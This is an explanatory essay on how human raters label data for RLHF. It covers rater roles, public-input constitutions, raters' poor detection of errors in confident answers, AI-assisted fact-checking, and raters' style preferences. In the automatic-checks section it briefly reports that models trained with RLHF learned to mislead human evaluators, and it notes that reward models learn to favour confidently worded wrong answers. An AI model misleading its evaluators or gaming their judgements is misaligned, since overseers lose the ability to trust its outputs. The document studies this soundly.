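Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also acknowledged the influence of the raters' own views and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. Many of these customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that researchers, raters or customers were the right people to decide.

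Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice in the same year. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, according to passages quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. They selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter workers by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

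Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religion, and a rater thinks all such jokes are harmful. At OpenAI, the rater could ask the researchers and follow their answer. The labels would be more consistent, but they would reflect the views of a few people at one company. Under Anthropic's approach, the rater would mark the joke as harmful, and the next rater might not. The labels would reflect more points of view, but there would be no record of what the raters had meant by "harmless".

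In its 2026 post, OpenAI argued against leaving such words undefined, because people have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse if the only rule is "be helpful and safe". OpenAI was writing about rules for models, but the argument applies just as well to instructions for raters.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what raters' judgements are for, and he distinguishes three roles those judgements can play.

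Coyne calls the raters' role "extension" when they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category.

Raters can also provide evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. It may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community believes, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 project and DeepMind's Sparrow in this category.

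If raters have authority, their decision counts because they made it. They act as a "mini-legislature" for the public, and the developer follows their decision even if it thinks they chose badly. Coyne doesn't believe a lone rater has this authority. A group might, if it is randomly chosen or representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decision.

One objection is that raters answer to the developer, which can dismiss them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then let them make decisions. That reply works only if the developer gives up control, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so in the projects above.

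### "Is this answer offensive?"

Suppose a chatbot quotes a song lyric that contains a slur. Nine raters are asked, "Is this answer offensive?" Five say yes and four say no. The question is compatible with every role, so some raters may be thinking of company policy and others of their neighbours. Coyne's analysis leads to a different procedure for each role:

| Role | Who should rate | A clearer question | How to check quality | How to combine the votes |
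|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this fit company policy? | Designers' own labels; agreement between raters | Usually one yes-or-no label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this offensive? | Agreement between raters | Usually one yes-or-no label |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | The share who said yes, here 56% |
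| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be unable to produce this? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | A fair voting rule, perhaps a majority |

For a factual question, a majority vote makes sense because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. But if both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority in a 5–4 split has only a 70% chance of being right, the same as a single rater. The size of the majority is therefore worth keeping even for factual questions.

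If a developer wants to know what a community thinks, it needs to know how the raters split. Suppose the nine raters compare two answers and five find A less offensive than B. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces that split when A scores 0.22 points higher than B. If the developer records only that A won, training pushes the scores further apart, as if everyone had agreed. OpenAI could not have recorded such splits for most InstructGPT comparisons, because it had only one rater label each of them to save money.

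Low agreement here also doesn't mean that the raters did poor work. If a developer removes the four dissenters, the dataset becomes more consistent but represents the community less accurately.

Coyne would treat offensiveness as a question about community standards. The developer would still have to choose the community, which matters if a slur mainly offends the people it targets. Coyne allows giving some groups more weight, but the reason would depend on the role.

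### Which roles can be combined?

Raters cannot both serve as an extension of the developer's judgment and have authority of their own. They have authority only if they are independent, and a developer takes away their independence by selecting them for agreement with its staff, training them on worked examples or overruling them.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they involve different standards. A rater who finds the lyric harmless but knows that the company bans slurs can't report both judgements with one label. Coyne makes an exception for designers who themselves want to follow the facts or a community's standards. These designers should choose raters who know those facts or standards, even if the raters disagree with the designers.

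Evidence and authority work best together. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict because jurors tend to get it right and because they were chosen at random. But a representative may have to choose between the truth and what the public wants.

Coyne is most concerned about developers that misdescribe the role they give raters. For example, a company might dismiss every rater who disagreed with its staff, then announce that the public had set its standards. It would appear to share responsibility for any harm while keeping nearly all the control.

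### Is Coyne's criticism of InstructGPT fair?

Coyne criticises OpenAI for telling raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whose understanding of those words to use. He suggests that vague instructions like this one may partly explain why raters often disagree.

The criticism is only partly fair. That sentence introduces a page of definitions, examples and rules for trade-offs, all written by OpenAI. A rater who had read the page and could ask the researchers questions had good reason to think that OpenAI's standard applied. The sentence also comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, so it is not direct evidence about the labels used in training. Coyne has a stronger case on borderline outputs, where OpenAI invited raters to use their own taste by telling them to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

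It is also uncertain how much raters disagree because they don't know whose standard to apply. In the earlier summary project, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another only about as often as InstructGPT's raters did. The researchers presumably knew whose standard they were applying, so much of the disagreement probably has another cause, although summaries are a different task. Coyne himself calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters.

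Coyne also sees a conflict in OpenAI's screening test. Asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they can identify treats them as sources of evidence, while the other tests reward agreement with researchers. OpenAI could reply that Coyne's own exception applies, because its stated aim was to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which meant raters had to follow standards other than their own. The test was still flawed, because researchers labelled the sensitive examples themselves, and a candidate who understood a group better than they did could lose marks for it.

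### A separate process for each quality

Coyne recommends that developers stop collecting one overall judgement and set up a separate process for each quality, with its own raters, question, checks and method of combining votes. The role would depend on what settles the question:

- **Factual accuracy.** People with relevant knowledge would judge whether a dose is correct.
- **Offensiveness.** A sample of the community would report its standards.
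- **Style.** The developer could decide between an excited and a neutral tone, since neither is correct and the company has a stake in how its product sounds.
- **Political controversy.** A representative group would decide, for example, whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that the election result is a fact, but thinks the choice to refuse needs democratic input.

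"Helpfulness" would also have to be split, since it covers both correctness and style. Relevance is harder to categorize, because the user knows best what they wanted but usually isn't the rater.

A developer could object that all this is too burdensome, and Coyne agrees that the burden of too many separate processes would eventually outweigh the benefit. A developer could also defend extension by arguing, as Coyne accepts, that it is clear who is responsible for the results if the company makes the judgements.

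Combining the qualities again is harder, because someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid offence. Coyne answers that an overall ranking already contains such a trade-off without stating it, and that the weights could also come from designers, evidence or a representative group. Setting the weights explicitly makes the choice visible, but the developer still has to decide who makes it.

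### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Huang and colleagues matched the sample to the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match it by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also left out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

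Participants voted on short statements about how the chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the organisers had removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

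A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. Support of 95% and 50% gives 0.48, which fails however large the first group is, so a large group can't outvote a small one. Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff only to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did equally well in mathematics and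 general knowledge.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the models were 22 Elo points apart, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. The score is labeled "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model did better.

The public had less control than the name suggests. Researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, moderated the rest, set the cutoff, merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions. The consensus score also removes statements that divide the groups, including those about the kind of political controversy that Coyne most wants a representative body to decide.

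OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. *Collective alignment* (2025) later reported another study, in which about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. But the Spec can be read in different ways, and the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

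Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, reports some of the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party, as long as it isn't manipulative in ways that exploit particular people or groups. Many participants also wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass political targeting, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed until it had better safeguards.

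In Coyne's terms, these participants gave evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI could reject their proposals. OpenAI also did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published criteria that participants had rated or written for individual prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10, for something a response should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave positive ratings both to a clear moral objection and to a neutral tone that doesn't scold.

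Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For the manager's question, this version includes a warning about legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype, but leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone. In a follow-up study with 982 people, scores based on either version predicted a little over 60% of individual choices between two answers and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

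## How well can raters judge accuracy?

Accuracy takes more work to judge than the other criteria. A rater can see at once whether an answer is fluent, polite or well laid out, but has to know the subject or look things up to tell whether it is true, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), specialists paid to compare long answers reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which introduces a test for reward models, reports that it was hard to get specialists to agree on which answers were correct, even when they were offered $250 an hour.

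Raters have more difficulty finding out what is true than applying the accuracy criterion. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two researchers used an answer key to mark replies to factual questions. They agreed on 92.5% of the 120 replies they both marked (Cohen's kappa 0.853). Raters who produce preference data usually have no answer key.

### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well a single overall score reflects particular faults. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

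- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as changing a detail from the article to be summarised
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the second group's scores from the first group's error reports:

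predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the score of a text with no errors. Each e is 1 if most raters found that type of error, 0 if most did not, and 0.5 if they were evenly split. Each w is the number of points the error takes off the score. The fitting method, Lasso regression, sets a weight to zero if including it would barely improve the predictions.

Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request also lowered it, but by much less. Four types of error had no weight, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so this doesn't show that raters would overlook harmful content or bad grammar if they saw more of it.

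A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters didn't mind false statements or that they didn't notice them. It may also understate how much raters minded, because the formula relies on the first group's reports. If that group missed an error, the formula counted the text as accurate, which would tend to pull the weight towards zero. The reports on factual errors were also the least consistent, with agreement between raters of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious.

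Hosking and colleagues also showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. A correct guide to changing a tyre, for example, should do badly on relevance if it appears under a question about making gin, but it should not lose marks for factual accuracy, because the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters gave these misplaced answers the lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected to find other faults. If so, even a separate accuracy label partly reflects the rater's general impression of the answer.

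### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the models to write either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the results, and the three researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

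| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in ordinary answers and nearly all of those in confident ones. They also ranked the three styles in the wrong order, rating confident answers the most accurate and cautious ones the least. A reward model trained on their judgements would learn to prefer confident answers, which had the most errors.

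The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models weren't necessarily being more careful. Technical language had little effect on the crowdworkers, who found errors in 4.4% of the answers that used it and 5.1% of those written in simple words.

The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but few could have checked much. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, the rater had to look for at least seven types of error in both answers.

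The study has several limits. The models date from 2023, and the raters were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subjects. The researchers acted as the experts, and they acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased. If they searched harder for errors in confident answers because they expected to find them there, the true effect is smaller than the one in the table.

### Expressions of doubt

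Raters also respond to doubt expressed in an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets of preference pairs used to train an OpenAssistant reward model. They looked for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "I'm not sure, but maybe". Emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), although the researchers had expected raters to favour them. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, plain statements did best and hedged ones worst.

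People take a plain statement as confident even without emphasis. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, and had them decide whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on plain openings almost 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on confident models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

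The raters had a small bias against hedges, and the reward model had a much larger one. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged means a plain answer would be preferred 99.7% of the time. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model on opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so it may score complete replies differently.

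A rater who can't check an answer has some reason to distrust hedges. In multiple-choice tests of nine models from 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that 53% of emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of hedged ones. That distrust does harm when neither answer is right. Guidelines such as LAION's rank an admission of ignorance above a false answer, but a rater can follow that rule only if they recognise the false answer.

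### Would specialist raters solve the problem?

Crowdworkers may be the wrong people to judge accuracy. Xu and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, and compared 50 of their written reasons for preferring an answer with 50 from crowdworkers on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their reasons and the crowdworkers in 20. One specialist rejected an answer that wrongly said blood thinners break down clots. Specialists were also twice as likely to cite completeness, while crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific details.

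This comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions, and the crowdworkers' reasons were optional and about a third as long. NVIDIA's data shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues searched their raters' reasons for words such as "accurate" and "incorrect". These words appeared in 62.4% of the reasons for science and mathematics prompts, where raters needed a relevant degree, and in 49.4% of the reasons for general prompts. But this difference may reflect the subject more than the raters, since facts matter less when a prompt asks for a story.

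Specialists also disagree with each other. In Xu and colleagues' study, their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues don't regard this as a failure by either specialist, because two specialists can notice the same faults and weigh them differently. Hiring specialists would therefore not remove all disagreement from overall rankings, even if they made no factual mistakes.

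Raters make mistakes when they judge accuracy. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in long research reports written by AI. The conditions favoured accurate judgements. Each specialist proposed questions on a subject in which they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew the work included hidden tests that they had to pass to earn full pay.

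For these tests, the researchers used 143 claims whose correct verdicts they already knew. They had planted errors in 120 of them, modelled on mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot study, such as reversing cause and effect or applying a result too broadly. The specialists judged 60.8% of the claims correctly. At least 33 of their 56 wrong verdicts were on claims with planted errors, since only 23 claims had none.

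Most questions to a chatbot are easier than this, so 60.8% is not a general estimate of how well specialists judge facts. But errors this frequent are a serious problem for long technical answers, because adding more specialists is difficult. Checking one claim can take hours, and Huang and colleagues argue that expertise is too fragmented for several qualified people to check each report. With only one specialist there can be no majority vote, and even two who agree may have made the same mistake.

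### More practice and better instructions

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested ordinary raters on an easier task. Crowdworkers checked 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality human raters. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict, from an average of between five and six raters per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

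When raters from the same pool did the task again later, with more experience, their individual accuracy was 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but spending more time on each sentence may also have helped. Raters averaged 4.6 minutes per sentence in the later round, compared with about 2.4 in the first. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was more accurate than either group, at 87.7%.

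Better instructions help when raters disagree about what a criterion means. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the two researchers also classified how certain each reply sounded, and their kappa was only 0.498 on the first attempt. They reread the definitions, classified the replies again and agreed on every one. Instructions can also direct raters' attention to particular errors. Hosking and colleagues asked the crowdworkers who had looked for specific errors to give an overall score as well. These scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen a list of errors.

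But instructions don't give raters more knowledge or time. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in confident answers had a clear definition of a factual error and had been told to look things up.

### Search results and AI explanations

Developers can also help raters check accuracy. DeepMind's fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

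On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore let people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, slightly better than the AI alone.

New groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Only the search results with selected quotations clearly helped, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters still had to reach their own verdict. With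 this help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters a short debate, with one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, and raters may have ignored the debate. Jain and colleagues cite similar results for CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI output. It beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

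Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were unaided.

An Australian study found a similar risk when people checked answers against a text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge an AI's answers about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. Participants saw the full article, three passages from it, or an AI's explanation of the answer:

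| Material shown | Seconds per answer | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different mistakes. People with an AI explanation accepted nearly every correct answer and more than half of the wrong ones. They were no less confident than the others. The problem was worse for lists and summaries than for short answers such as a place name.

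Irons and colleagues instructed the AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes said that a wrong answer was wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence that one-sided explanations mislead people than that honest critiques do. However, DeepMind's fact-checker was meant to give correct verdicts, and those also misled people.

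Specialists made much better use of AI verdicts. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues had specialists judge claims, then showed them an AI's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed. They repeated this with stronger AI systems, and accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. In the first round, specialists corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the claims and changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one on only 2.8%. They correctly rejected the AI's verdict on another 13.3%.

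The experts knew the subject and had committed to a verdict before they saw the AI's, and both probably made them harder to mislead. But they saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group reviewed the claims again without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Building the dataset of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, and the same effort per item would be expensive for a preference dataset with tens of thousands of pairs.

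### Where automatic checks have replaced raters

A program can now check whether some answers are correct, without a rater. Wang and colleagues describe training with such checks in mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming. The checks take few resources to run, and a confident tone doesn't affect them. People are easier to fool, even in these subjects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well students with Python experience judged programs and how well other evaluators judged answers to written questions. Both groups made more mistakes with output from a model after RLHF than with output from the same model before it.

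An automatic check covers only what its author thought to include. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or unsuited to its project. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI judges predicted which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. When the code completed a file the developer was working on, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether it worked and less to whether it was clear. In chat, the judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones.

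People can't predict these preferences reliably either. On 30 examples, human annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's choice 83% of the time for code completion, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. Mittal and colleagues point out that clarity can depend on a team's conventions, which an outsider seeing one block of code may not know.

Other answers can't be checked by running a program. A story has no correct pace or plot. A summary of medical research contains claims that are true or false, but someone has to find and interpret the evidence. AI fact-checkers can now do much of this work. In DeepMind's best-performing system, people judged only the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, about 15% of the total.

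## How much do relevance and coherence count beside length and style?

Relevance, coherence, length and formatting are easier for raters to judge than accuracy. Researchers estimate how much each of these four matters to raters by comparing the features of answers with the labels raters gave them. When answers differ in relevance, the difference can affect raters' choices about as strongly as formatting does. Coherence now has little effect on those choices, mainly because nearly all answers are coherent. The effect of length varies between datasets, and some of it is probably justified.

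### Separate scores for each quality

Before HelpSteer3, NVIDIA built two datasets in which raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on the same five criteria, including overall helpfulness. In the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 200 contractors in the United States scored 37,120 answers, all written by one NVIDIA model. The second, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has 21,362 answers from a wider and mostly stronger set of models. About 1,000 people took part, and at least three scored each answer.

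The table gives the average of each score and its correlation with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Score | HelpSteer: average | HelpSteer: correlation | HelpSteer2: average | HelpSteer2: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.84 | 0.85 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 0.63 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
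| Complexity | 1.44 | 0.24 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

A regression on the first dataset suggests that coherence adds little to a prediction of helpfulness once the correctness score is known. The four scores together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness). Coherence looks fairly important on its own because coherent answers were mostly correct too.

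HelpSteer2, like HelpSteer3, has no separate score for relevance, and its raters judged much of it under correctness. The correlation of 0.94 therefore reflects both truth and relevance, which can't be separated using these scores. The correlation may also be too high, because the same person gave all five scores, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters who dislike an answer tend to find other faults in it.

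Helpfulness scores also partly reflect relevance. In one example from the guidelines, a user pastes a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness. A full sentence saying there are no religious comments gets 3, even though both get full marks for correctness and coherence.

### When nearly every answer is coherent

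Between the two datasets, the average coherence score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 and its correlation with helpfulness fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to stronger models, which seldom write anything incoherent. Coherence can only explain why raters preferred one answer to another if the two answers differ in coherence. A low correlation is therefore compatible with raters who would reject any muddled answer they saw.

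Raters also agreed less about coherence than about correctness. After NVIDIA filtered its data, chance-corrected agreement was 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for correctness. In the first round of collection, agreement on coherence was only 0.17, and NVIDIA had to clarify points such as whether raters should consider earlier turns of the conversation. Inconsistent scores weaken a correlation even when the quality being scored matters.

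A better test is to make answers worse on purpose. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare such answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. This fits the explanation that coherence affects ratings most when it is missing, though bad grammar is only one kind of incoherence and some of the judges were not human.

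### The reasons raters wrote down

NVIDIA also asked raters to choose between the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt and to explain their choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a language model to classify 6,618 of these explanations by the qualities they discussed:

| Quality discussed | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| How informative the answers were | 63.7% |
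| How well written | 38.0% |
| How relevant | 36.7% |
| How concise | 19.7% |
| How truthful | 16.0% |
| How well structured | 13.5% |
| How logically sound | 9.8% |
| Grammar | 1.5% |

Relevance came up more than twice as often as truthfulness. Raters may still have cared at least as much about truth, since both answers may have been true. When the classifier used the broader category "correctness or completeness", 61.4% of explanations fell into it.

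Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned what Wang and colleagues called stylistic factors, such as whether an answer was friendly, funny or persuasive. They attribute the low share to their guidelines, which directed raters to the substance of the answers. But they counted structure as part of coherence and concision as part of verbosity, so the 5.9% excludes explanations that mentioned only those aspects of style.

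NVIDIA's guidelines told raters to consider formatting third, after following instructions and correctness, and clarity fourth. If two answers were both correct and followed the instructions, raters could call one of them "better" for its formatting alone. The guidelines also told raters to penalise needless length and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. A reward model that learned from this dataset to score tidy lists higher would therefore have learned one of NVIDIA's own criteria.

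Raters' explanations are imperfect evidence because people often can't say what swayed them. For instance, the crowdworkers who rated confident answers as more accurate probably wouldn't have given confidence as their reason.

### Finding differences without asking raters

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for raters' preferences in the choices themselves. Earlier researchers usually picked a quality, such as length or politeness, and then tested whether raters favoured it. This method first finds out how the paired answers differ, and so can turn up preferences that nobody thought to test. It has three steps:

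1. **Find the differences.** Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features. It may use only about four of them for any one pair, which pushes each feature towards a single recognisable difference.
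2. **Name them.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if its labels match the feature's values more closely than chance would explain.
3. **Test them against the choices.** A regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

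The regression has the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The weights β and γ show how much the feature and the length matter, α is a constant, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. Without ℓ, a feature such as "gives detailed examples" could seem to matter merely because answers with examples are longer.

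Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate. They shuffled the order of the answers, so a gain of 36 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins roughly 68% of the time and the other wins 32%.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers. Correctness might have dominated the choices on those questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore allow a comparison of relevance with style, but not of either with accuracy.

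### Direct answers and bullet points

Two preferences appeared consistently across the datasets: raters liked answers that were direct and on topic, and they liked structured formatting more than paragraphs. These are some of the largest effects, with two smaller ones from HH-RLHF, the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
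| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions instead of an ethical, philosophical or social critique | +36 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs, not lists | −48 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
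| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |

In Community Alignment, formatting had an even larger effect than directness. With length held constant, an answer in paragraphs beat one with lists in only about 26% of comparisons. But raters differed on this more than on any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs, and the strength of the preference varied with age, gender and education. A single reward model trained on all the labels would learn the majority's preference for lists.

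The result for sustainability reflects a preference for relevant answers. About 75% of these raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In one example, a beginner asks for help building a website. The winning answer suggests starting with the site's purpose and audience, while the losing one recommends a hosting company that uses renewable energy. A reward model might learn from such pairs to mark down any mention of sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

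The effects also depend on who is judging and where. Jokes and informal language helped answers on Reddit, where users voted on one another's comments, but hurt them in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on both datasets therefore learns from conflicting labels.

On average, these 32 features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, but in HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%. They do match many of the reasons raters gave. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

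### Preferences that a dataset can't measure

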